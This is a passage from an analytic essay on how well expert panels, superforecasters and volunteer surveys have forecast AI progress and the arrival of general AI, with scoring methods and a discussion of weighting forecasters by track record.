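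A judge can consider everything a system does and then answer yes or no. Astral Codex Ten sums up this rule as "whatever Nick Bostrom says goes". The rule would avoid a stalemate like the one between Huang and Walsh, because only Bostrom's view would count.

The drawback, as with LEAP's vote among its members, is that participants have to forecast the judge's decision as well as progress in AI. Someone could be fairly sure that general AI will exist by 2030 and still give a low probability, because Bostrom might take years to decide that it does. The forecasts for 2100 are even harder to interpret, because Bostrom would be 127 by then.

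The 2030 question will also test the two groups unevenly. If Bostrom affirms AGI by then, the result will favour the AI experts over the superforecasters by nine to one, the ratio of their probabilities. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.

### The first 38 answers

In September 2025 the organisers scored the 38 questions whose outcomes they knew. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results. Four of the questions were about AI achievements: scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts), and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025.

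| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts gave the actual outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but the outcomes surprised both groups. The superforecasters also underestimated spending. Their median forecast for the computing cost of the largest AI experiment by 2024 was $35 million, but by mid-2023 a leak had already put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million.

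The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. Making a kilogram of hydrogen with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

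Domain experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate across all the scored questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. On a bell curve, that is the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Educated members of the public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of the participants.

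How the organisers combined the forecasts mattered much more than who made them. Taking the median of the participants' answers improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, which is equivalent to moving from the middle of the field to the 84th percentile and is more than five times the gap between the groups. The median of a few dozen decent forecasters is therefore usually a better choice than one excellent forecaster, which is also roughly what the equal-weighted versions of Cooke's panels suggest. As with the energy forecasts, though, combining the answers didn't remove the error that most participants shared, which here was to expect too little from AI.

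Individuals also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Even the median forecast showed only weak signs of beating the no-change rule, and no signs of beating the trend rule. Tetlock's political experts had lost to similar rules. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the tournament's questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have done very badly on the four AI outcomes, so its good overall score is no reason to use it for general AI.

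### Accuracy by 2025 and beliefs about 2100

The organisers also compared each participant's accuracy over three years on the resolved questions with that person's estimates of several risks to humanity by 2100. All of the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate.

This result matters because weighting forecasters by their record can change a group's estimate only if accuracy and opinion go together. For any set of weights:

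weighted average = plain average + r × (spread of weights / average weight) × spread of forecasts

Here r is the correlation between people's weights and their forecasts, and the spreads are standard deviations. Suppose the forecasts have a spread of ten percentage points and the weights have a spread equal to their average. Weighting then moves the estimate by five points if the correlation is 0.5, but by only half a point if it is 0.05. When r is near zero, the design of the weights hardly affects the estimate.

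Some participants' views of 2100 may still be better than others', despite the near-zero correlation. Thirty-eight questions give a noisy measure of skill, and participants who are all fairly skilled are hard to tell apart. Even if all 169 people had answered every question, a correlation would have needed to reach about 0.15 to be significant, so the organisers could easily have missed a weak one.

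The short-run questions may also have been the wrong ones for judging whose risk forecasts to trust. Morris, writing with the organisers, points out that experts and superforecasters agreed on many of these questions while disagreeing strongly about the risks they were supposed to predict. If two people give an event the same probability, its outcome is no evidence of which of them is right about anything else. The groups' forecasts for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY in 2030 hardly differ, so the next round of scores on those tests probably won't show which group is more accurate either.

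*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and who do so more freely when nobody will soon prove them wrong. That may be true, but someone who thinks AI will be harmless for 20 years and deadly after that would make the same forecasts.

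One reason not to apply the lack of correlation directly to dates for general AI is that most of the accuracy score came from other subjects. A participant could score well by being right about hydrogen, carbon capture and nuclear weapons while knowing little about AI.

The long-run views compared were also about risk rather than when general AI would arrive, and the two are only loosely connected. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. When the organisers told them to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, the figure rose to 1%, still only a third of the domain experts' 3%. So most of the disagreement was about what general AI would do once it existed. We can therefore infer little about when accurate forecasters expected general AI from the finding that they held no particular view of the danger.

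In a separate survey, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected general AI soon and people who expected it late were about equally accurate about AI benchmarks in 2025. This is the same negative result on a question more relevant to forecasting when general AI will arrive, though over a short period. Respondents' largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI suspects that some respondents ignored the existing trend and others expected companies not to publish high scores.

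### Do four misses disqualify the superforecasters?

Superforecasters can reasonably argue that getting all four AI outcomes wrong may amount to one mistake, because all four depended heavily on the rapid improvement of language models, as did many of the 32 survey tasks.

Treating each group as a single forecaster and comparing the probabilities in the table gives a rough estimate of how strongly the outcomes favour the experts. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to one. If they were effectively a single event, the evidence would be worth one typical ratio, a little under three to one. The true figure lies somewhere in between, and a ratio of three to one would be only suggestive.

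Superforecasters have also done well elsewhere. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), by Good Judgment, reports their results on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares people with AI systems. On questions from prediction markets, the superforecasters beat the best AI, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this comparison. By July 2026 the benchmark's organisers were reporting that AI had caught up, which Good Judgment disputed, as *The copier line* recounts. Even a draw with the best AI systems would suggest that superforecasters are still good at ordinary forecasting questions.

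Critics accept this but doubt whether skill at elections and markets carries over to AI, which only the tournament's AI questions tested. All four misses came from misjudging the pace of AI progress, which is also what a date for general AI depends on most. A single error about that pace therefore damages a forecast of 2060 more than a single error about hydrogen does.

McCluskey's account suggests how the mistake happened. Many superforecasters he met thought that progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Seventy-five years of overpromising supported this view, and their habit of expecting less change than enthusiasts do had served them well on carbon capture. He couldn't get them to look closely enough at the technology to see why this time might be different. When the organisers went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT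 and GPT-4, most did not want to change their forecasts.

This is a good reason to give the superforecasters' date of 2060 less weight than their general record would justify. It is a weaker reason to adopt the experts' date of 2046, because that date came from nine AI specialists, and the experts also gave the four AI outcomes an average chance of only one in four.

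## The monthly expert panel and the yearly open survey of 2025 and 2026

Most forecasts from the 2022 tournament predate ChatGPT, so they can't show what the same people would say now. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a monthly panel called LEAP. The institute asks the same people five or six questions each month. It plans to continue for at least three years and to repeat some of the questions.

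The panel began with 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. Murphy and colleagues sought experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, and 12 of those who joined had appeared on *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. A reporter might well interview the same people, but the LEAP researchers ask them all the same questions and score their answers.

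### Forty-four minutes a month

| | AI Impacts survey, 2023 | LEAP, first three surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who answered | 2,778 | 339 |
| Where the organisers found them | Authors of recent papers at six AI venues | Citation rankings, AI companies, economics conferences, think tanks and recommendations |
| Typical time per survey | About 15 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Payment | Typically $50 | $167, plus prizes for accuracy and for good written reasons |
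| Same people asked again | No | Yes |

LEAP's experts spend about eight minutes on each question, while AI Impacts' respondents probably had a minute or two to estimate the date of general AI. The superforecasters on the panel take even longer, a median of 90 minutes per survey.

Despite this careful design, the response rate was low. The organisers invited about 4,000 people across the four kinds of expert, and 280 of them, or 7%, completed at least one survey. AI Impacts got 15%. Among LEAP's respondents, 28% had ties to the effective altruism movement and 8% worked at leading AI labs, compared with 14% and 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invitation list, and the results hardly changed. Weighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as willingness to answer monthly questionnaires.

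Members also explain their forecasts, and they wrote 1.7 million words in the first three surveys. These explanations let readers check the reasons as well as the numbers, which supplies some of what a questionnaire normally loses compared with an interview. One question asked for the best score AI would reach on FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems that take experts hours or days. A mathematician on the panel gave a low forecast, arguing that language models are "linguistic pattern-replication machines" and that advanced mathematics needs conceptual creativity. Another member thought AI companies weren't focused on mathematics. A third pointed out that scores had been rising by about five points every couple of months.

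The organisers also measure how much of the spread in the forecasts comes from disagreement. They combine all the experts' ranges into one distribution and split its variance into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between experts' forecasts

Across LEAP's questions, the two parts are almost equal, at 49% and 51%. Even if the experts settled all their disagreements, about half of the variance would remain because each expert is also unsure.

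### A vote share mistaken for a probability

LEAP's first survey described three possible states of AI in 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and an effective collaborator in the moderate one. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people in most fields, writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer. According to the launch paper, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

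A critic pointed out that the organisers had asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched the state of AI, rather than asking for those chances. A scenario can be the best match of three without being a good description. More seriously, a predicted vote share is not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to get 45% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will lose.

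A member who reports the average share they expect is in effect calculating this:

expected share = chance of rapid progress × share who choose "rapid" if it happens + chance of no rapid progress × share who choose "rapid" anyway

Suppose 80% of the panel would recognise rapid progress and choose "rapid" if it happened. A member who puts the chance of rapid progress at 25%, and thinks 4% of the panel would choose "rapid" even if it didn't happen, expects 23% to choose it overall. A member who puts the chance at only 5%, but thinks 20% would choose "rapid" even if it didn't happen, also expects 23%. The published figure is therefore compatible with very different beliefs about how likely rapid progress is.

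The organisers accepted the criticism and corrected the paper, which now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The paper had used this figure as its main evidence that experts expect slower progress in general capabilities than company leaders do. That conclusion may still be right, since the experts expected about half of the panel to choose the moderate scenario. But the organisers had misread the answers to their own question, even though they were careful and several of them specialised in forecasting. They had published the exact wording, so an outsider could notice the mistake, which is rarely possible with a newspaper quotation.

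### General AI by 2050, if the panel agrees

For its forecast of general AI in April and May 2026, LEAP did ask for a probability. Members gave the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the year in which they would expect this if it happened at all. The target was LEAP's affordable commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals at most non-physical work. (A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement describes a harder one, beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks.)

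The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. The median dates, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, are conditional on that agreement. Superforecasters now give the earlier date, whereas in the 2022 tournament they expected a much easier target to be met 14 years later than the experts did.

People often repeat 2050 without the condition that general AI arrives at all, which makes it sound closer than the experts think it is. If the chance of arrival is 80%, and half of that falls by 2050, the chance of arrival by 2050 is 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. A straight line from the experts' conditional 50% in 2050 to their 75% in 2065 puts that point at about 2057. This is approximate, since the medians of separate answers need not fit together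 exactly.

As with Bostrom's verdict in the tournament, waiting for the panel's vote can push the date even later. Members have much to dispute because the definition requires success in every occupation, and one exception is enough for them to withhold agreement. A panel with funding for a few years also may not exist in 2050 to hold the vote.

LEAP has a great advantage over earlier surveys because it can track how individuals' views change. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose nearly twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

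### Five-year forecasts that lasted months

The organisers have not yet published an accuracy report on the panel, but AI progress has already exceeded several of the panel's forecasts. The figures below are group medians.

| What members forecast | Forecasts | What happened | Source for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 | Experts 31%, superforecasters similar, public 27% | About 40% | Todd |
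| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2027 | Experts 55%, superforecasters similar, public 38% | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | Experts 75%, superforecasters similar, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute |
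| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |

A forecaster's median can be wrong even when the range around it is sensible. The median expert's 25th to 75th percentile range for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 23% to 41%, which just included the outcome. The range for the end of 2027 was 38% to 70%, and AI passed the top of it at least 15 months early. The median expert gave only a one-in-four chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030.

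LEAP scores such ranges with a rule that penalises each of the three values separately. If a member says there is a probability q that the outcome will fall below some value, the penalty is:

- q × (outcome − value) if the outcome is higher;
- (1 − q) × (value − outcome) if the outcome is lower.

Under this rule, as under the Brier score, members do best on average by saying what they believe. The total penalty for each group's median answers for the end of 2025 is about 9 for the experts and 16 for the public. At a FrontierMath score of 94%, the forecasts for 2027 already have penalties of about 52 for the experts and 78 for the public. The experts did better than the public on FrontierMath, but their own penalty grew by more than the gap between the groups.

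The member who noticed the five-point rises had found a better method than most. AI had scored 19% in April 2025, and extending that pace gives about 40% at the end of the year, which matches the actual result. The same pace gives about 62% for September 2026, which is far below the actual 94% but already above the experts' median for the end of 2027. Individuals in the 2022 tournament had also failed to beat a rule that extended the trend.

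The experts' miss on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, was less serious than it looks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a score of 33% by the end of 2030, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost immediately. But a reader commented that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems between them. Each problem is worth almost seven points, so luck matters a great deal, especially since the question counts the best score that any model achieves. However, Todd gives a later figure of 53% by the end of 2025, which makes luck a weaker explanation.

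The experts' short-term and long-term forecasts of task length seem inconsistent. METR measures how long a software task takes a human expert and finds the length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. This was 1.5 hours when the spring 2026 survey began. The experts forecast 3.4 hours by December, which implied a doubling about every seven months. Eight hours is only one and a quarter doublings beyond that, yet the same experts forecast it for 2030, which implies a doubling every two and a half to three years. Progress could slow that abruptly, but the experts may have judged each number separately, as many of AI Impacts' respondents seem to have done. The superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028, which fits their short-term forecast better.

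LEAP did better than AI Impacts on a question about famous mathematical problems. In 2025 the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, or substantially help to, by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. Interpolating between those forecasts gives a 50% chance by about 2037, compared with the median of about 2054 from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey. LEAP's question was easier to satisfy because it counted substantial help. The 2037 estimate was still 11 years too late, and the 20% forecast for 2030 has a squared error of 0.64.

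Some events will seem to prove a forecast wrong without meeting the terms of its question. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey that closed on 10 June. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not settle the question because the models had already been released.

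### The volunteers who expected general AI by 2030

The website AI Digest runs a yearly forecasting survey that anyone can join. It recruited 421 people for the 2025 edition, mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. The respondents were also unusually worried. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

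Half of the volunteers expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Epoch AI defines HLMI in the same words as AI Impacts, and that definition covers every task. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes it as beating people at every cognitive task, which would exclude physical tasks such as folding laundry. Even allowing for that difference, the volunteers expected general AI much sooner than LEAP's experts did.

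They then forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025.

| Question | Starting point given | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Hacking competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
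| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Epoch AI judged the benchmark forecasts mostly right. Participants could also give a range that should contain the outcome 80% of the time, and on the five benchmarks these ranges did so 81% of the time on average. However, only about a third of participants gave a range, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

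Revenue forecasts missed by the most, and just 58% of the intervals contained the outcome. The survey had given an outdated starting figure, and the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many participants used growth rates of at most threefold, which would have given only $19.2 billion even from the true figure. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold in a year. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own danger ratings for its models. The median chances were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for help with biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time.

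### Knowledge, or the right mood for 2025?

The volunteers and LEAP's experts both forecast what the best FrontierMath score would be at the end of 2025. The volunteers forecast 40% about half a year before LEAP's experts forecast 31%, so the volunteers came closer to the actual score with less information.

The volunteers' combined forecast was accurate partly by accident, because two opposite errors nearly cancelled. About a third of the volunteers answered before December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high afterwards. If Epoch AI means percentage points, the later volunteers overestimated by as much as LEAP's experts underestimated.

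Volunteers who expected HLMI by 2030 scored almost the same as those who expected it later (−0.014 and 0.059 on average, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2). This suggests that optimism doesn't explain the volunteers' success. But nearly everyone in the survey was an optimist by LEAP's standards, so the comparison can't show how real sceptics would have done.

The results of the AI Futures Project's staff, who expect general AI very soon, are some evidence that their forecasts reflect knowledge. Of 413 ranked participants, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. They did especially well on hacking, where AI progressed faster than the median forecast, and on public concern, which rose more slowly than the median forecast. General excitement about AI would have helped them on hacking but hurt them on public concern. Their worst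 results came from expecting too much progress on software and machine-learning tasks. These rankings include only staff who agreed to share their names. Their colleague Eli Lifland chose the scoring method and decided the outcomes, though he kept his own name off the leaderboard.

The volunteers probably knew something, most likely because they followed benchmark trends closely, but a year of fast progress also made them look more skilled than they were. A year of slow progress would test this properly, but progress in 2026 has not been slow.

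The AI Futures Project says that accurate benchmark forecasts, taken naively, suggest that the world is on track for HLMI in 2030. Forecasters dispute that inference. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, whose median for general AI was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. They disagree mainly about what benchmark scores imply for general AI, so both could forecast every score correctly and still differ by decades on when it will arrive.

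### Todd's ranking of the groups

Todd's review comes closest to directly comparing informal and structured forecasts. He found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic and almost everyone else was too pessimistic. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and experts somewhat less. By his account, people who made bold statements in interviews did better than a carefully chosen panel with prizes for accuracy.

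Revenue figures support Todd's broader point that almost everyone expected too little. *AI 2027*, the aggressive scenario that Kokotajlo and Lifland helped to write, put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

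Todd's ranking of superforecasters and experts is doubtful. Murphy and colleagues found that the two groups mostly agreed in LEAP's first three surveys, and that when they disagreed, experts usually expected more progress. Their forecasts on FrontierMath were similar. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected AI to complete longer tasks than experts did, and they expected general AI sooner. Todd's ranking therefore fits the latest surveys less well than it fits the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did.

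Todd also compares most groups by whether their central forecasts were too high or too low, which ignores how sure the forecasters were. And he is a member of LEAP, a panel whose forecasts he is grading.

The place of company leaders is even harder to defend, because they didn't answer the panel's questions. LEAP's experts had to give a number for FrontierMath, with a date and a rule for settling the forecast. The leaders chose their own subjects and wording, so Todd had to decide what would count as a correct forecast. A fair test would give Altman, Amodei and Hassabis the same questionnaire.

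LEAP comes closest to that test with its industry members, 20 of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If inside knowledge explained the leaders' success, these members might forecast faster progress than the professors. Yet Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. Perhaps 20 people are too few to shift the results, or the leaders' optimism owes more to their position than to what they know. More simply, the panel may be missing answers from the people who know most, because several members skip questions on which they have inside information.

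## Can experts on general AI be weighted by track record?

Even if company leaders, professors and superforecasters all answered the same questionnaire, someone would have to decide how much weight to give each answer. Cooke's panels set these weights using seed questions, and usually forecast better as a result. Doing the same for general AI means working out who is good at forecasting it before it arrives.

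### What top forecasters expected in 2022

The closest thing to a date for general AI weighted by track record comes from Metaculus. Its question *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first…* opened in July 2020 and asked users to predict what date top forecasters would give for general AI in July 2022.

The top forecasters expected general AI in June 2030, which was sooner than most of the 81 people who tried to predict their answer thought it would be. These participants could revise their predictions until late April 2022. Their median was May 2035, and their combined forecast gave only a one-in-four chance that the top forecasters' date would be before May 2031.

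Whether the top forecasters also expected general AI sooner than other Metaculus users depends on the definition. At the end of October 2022, the site's users predicted 2028 under its loose conditions and 2040 under its strict ones. It's unclear from the title of the question about top forecasters which conditions applied. Their date was slightly later than the crowd's if they had the loose conditions in mind, and ten years earlier if they had the strict ones in mind. Either comparison is rough because opinion was changing quickly. Hadshar quotes a team in the 2022 tournament that had seen one Metaculus date for general AI move 15 years earlier "in recent months".

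| Group | Why these people | What they forecast | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Metaculus forecasters, July 2022 | Standing on the site | General AI, definition unclear | 2030 |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | Strong results on Metaculus and in contests | A machine passes a very hard Turing test | 2043 |
| Tournament superforecasters, October 2022 | Accuracy in earlier tournaments | One system passes four tests | 2060 |
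| Tournament experts, October 2022 | Knowledge of AI or other risks | One system passes four tests | 2046 |
| Metaculus users, October 2022 | Anyone could join | Metaculus's strict conditions | 2040 |
| AI Impacts respondents, summer 2022 | Recent AI papers | Machines do every task (HLMI) | 2060 |

The first three groups all consist of people with unusually good records, earned in different contests, but their dates are up to 30 years apart. Differences in definition can't explain all of that gap. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters, and the tournament's superforecasters both predicted when a machine would pass a Turing test. In Samotsvety's version, the machine has to hold its own against a person in the top 5%, and that person can also consult experts, yet Samotsvety's date is 17 years earlier.

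By July 2026 the crowd's date under the strict conditions had moved to November 2030, according to Metaculus. If the top forecasters of 2022 meant the same conditions, the crowd took four years to reach their view. Both groups could still be wrong, even if they agree.

### No Cooke panel on general AI

Nobody appears to have published a forecast of general AI that uses Cooke's method, although people in the field know about it. *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* lists Cooke's 1991 book in its references.

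The closest published protocol deals with AI risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much language models would help people carry out cyberattacks. Its experts follow IDEA, a version of Delphi in which they discuss their first estimates as a group. For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and the probability that the true value lies between the two extremes. In a typical question, experts are given the hardest coding task an AI can do, then estimate how likely a crime group with that AI would be to develop a certain kind of malware.

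The experts do some simple calibration exercises first, and superforecasters question their reasoning during the discussion. But the exercises don't affect anyone's weight. When a computer simulation combines the answers, it draws on every expert equally often.

Murray and colleagues also ran a small test that resembles seed questions. They falsified three of 12 probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and sent all 12 to a cybersecurity expert to review. The expert objected to all three. This is good evidence that the expert was paying attention and knew the subject, though spotting a bad estimate is easier than making a good one.

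A single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so adding a long set of seed questions would be asking a lot of them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from specialists as one of the obstacles to such models.

### What seed questions about AI would test

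Panels such as LEAP ask new questions about AI every month, so finding enough resolved ones for a Cooke panel is now easy. Questions that test the judgment needed to forecast a date decades away are much harder to find.

| Possible seed question | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark score six months from now | Quick and clear answer | Mostly tests whether someone has the current pace right |
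| AI companies' revenue next year | Covers use as well as capability | A few companies share the same boom |
| A forecast that someone made ten years ago | Similar horizon to the target | Few experts made one with a probability attached |
| An obscure fact about past AI progress | Answer available at once | May test memory more than foresight |

AI Impacts could try the third kind now by scoring the ten-year forecasts from its 2016 survey and asking the same people for a new date. However, each person forecast too few tasks to distinguish skill from luck.

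Staff at AI companies are also hard to weight by track record. Someone who has already seen the next model's results will do very well on a question about benchmark scores in six months. The weights would then reward access to information, which is useful for forecasting 2027 but may not help with the 2040s.

### Ten questions and one pace of progress

Benchmark scores tend to rise together, which can distort the weights. Suppose a panel has two experts, Helen and Ivan. Helen expects fast progress and gives each of ten benchmarks an 80% chance of reaching a target within a year, while Ivan gives each one 20%. Helen also puts the chance of general AI by 2035 at 70%, and Ivan puts it at 10%, so with equal weights the panel's forecast is 40%.

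Suppose fast and slow years are equally likely, and nobody can tell in advance which is coming. Each benchmark has a 90% chance of reaching its target in a fast year and a 10% chance in a slow year. The organisers give each expert a weight inversely proportional to their Brier score.

| | Fast year, nine targets reached | Slow year, one target reached |
|---|---|---|
| Helen's Brier score | 0.10 | 0.58 |
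| Ivan's Brier score | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Helen's share of the weight | 85% | 15% |
| Panel's chance of general AI by 2035 | 61% | 19% |

The panel's forecast is three times as high after a fast year as after a slow one, even though neither expert knew anything about the coming year. If the ten results were independent and each had an even chance, nine or more benchmarks would reach their targets only about 1% of the time. Because all ten depend on the same pace of progress, this happens 37% of the time, so Helen has a good chance of earning an excellent record through optimism alone.

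Any two of these results have a correlation of 0.64. By the formula for correlated observations used for the 32 survey tasks, the ten questions are equivalent to about 1.48 independent ones, and a hundred benchmarks would be equivalent to 1.55. Adding benchmarks from the same year only makes the estimate of that year's pace more precise.

A fast year is evidence that general AI is closer, and Ivan can respond to it by bringing his own date forward. If he does, and the organisers also shift weight to Helen, they count the fast year twice.

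Organisers could remove the effect of the overall pace of AI progress by asking which of two benchmarks will rise further, since general optimism doesn't help anyone answer that. But the date of general AI depends heavily on the pace, which such questions don't test. Organisers could also include outcomes that enthusiasts are likely to get wrong, such as effects on employment, or score people over many years. Scoring over many years is the most reliable option but the least practical, because if the pace changes every two years or so, ten independent readings of it take 20 years.

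### Should accurate forecasters count for more?

The argument for weighting experts by short-run accuracy is that forecasting skill lasts. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) describe a growing body of research in which people with accurate records tend to stay accurate. Their own study covered two seasons of a geopolitical tournament.

For years, Metaculus published a combined forecast that weighted each user by past performance, alongside a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. It retired the performance-weighted version in November 2024. Users began with a reputation slightly below zero, and each resolved question raised or lowered it according to how they had done against other users. The formula also pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%, so its results can't be credited to the weights alone.

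For questions resolved in 2021, Metaculus's FAQ gives nearly the same Brier score for the weighted forecasts (0.107) as for the ordinary ones (0.108). The gap was much larger for the 13 AI questions that Metaculus's record at one point included and that had been open at least a year before they resolved. On those questions, a year before resolution, the weighted forecasts scored 0.107 and the ordinary ones 0.254, which is slightly worse than saying 50% every time. Thirteen questions about one technology are weak evidence, for the same reason that Helen's ten are.

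Critics reply that this kind of skill may not carry over to general AI. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy over three years had no detectable link to their views of the risks by 2100. Forecasters who do well a year ahead may do so by following the news closely, which would help less with forecasts for 2045.

That reply leads some people to prefer equal weights. They can also cite the forecast combination puzzle, in which weights estimated from past results are often so noisy or biased that a plain average does better. *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, by a Metaculus employee, used 1,033 yes-or-no questions with at least 50 forecasters each to compare the whole crowd with the five to 30 participants who had the best reputations. The top group almost always did worse than the whole crowd. Even leaving out the people with the worst reputations made the forecast slightly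 less accurate.

Part of this may be an artefact. A large crowd always includes somebody who has just updated, while a few experts' forecasts can go stale. The reputations measured participation as well as skill. But the ordinary crowd forecast is hard to beat. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* reports that it outperformed 99.5% of entrants in Astral Codex Ten's 2023 forecasting contest and 97.7% in 2024.

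The best argument against equal weights also comes from the employee's test. Metaculus's weighted forecast, which kept everybody but gave accurate users more influence, beat the ordinary one in most comparisons. Moderate weighting therefore seemed to help, although discarding all but the best forecasters was a mistake. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because the organisers decide whom to invite. If they invite 30 economists and 10 engineers, the economists get three-quarters of the weight.

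### When Epoch AI weighted the forecasters

In 2023, Epoch AI tried weighting forecasts of general or transformative AI, using its staff's opinions in place of scores. Staff members judged how likely each forecaster or group was to be well calibrated on this problem, and Epoch AI averaged their answers. Epoch AI warned in its review that the forecasts used different definitions.

| Forecast | Weight | Chance by 2050 | 50% date |
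|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 60% | 2043 |
| Metaculus users | 0.23 | 63% | 2039 |
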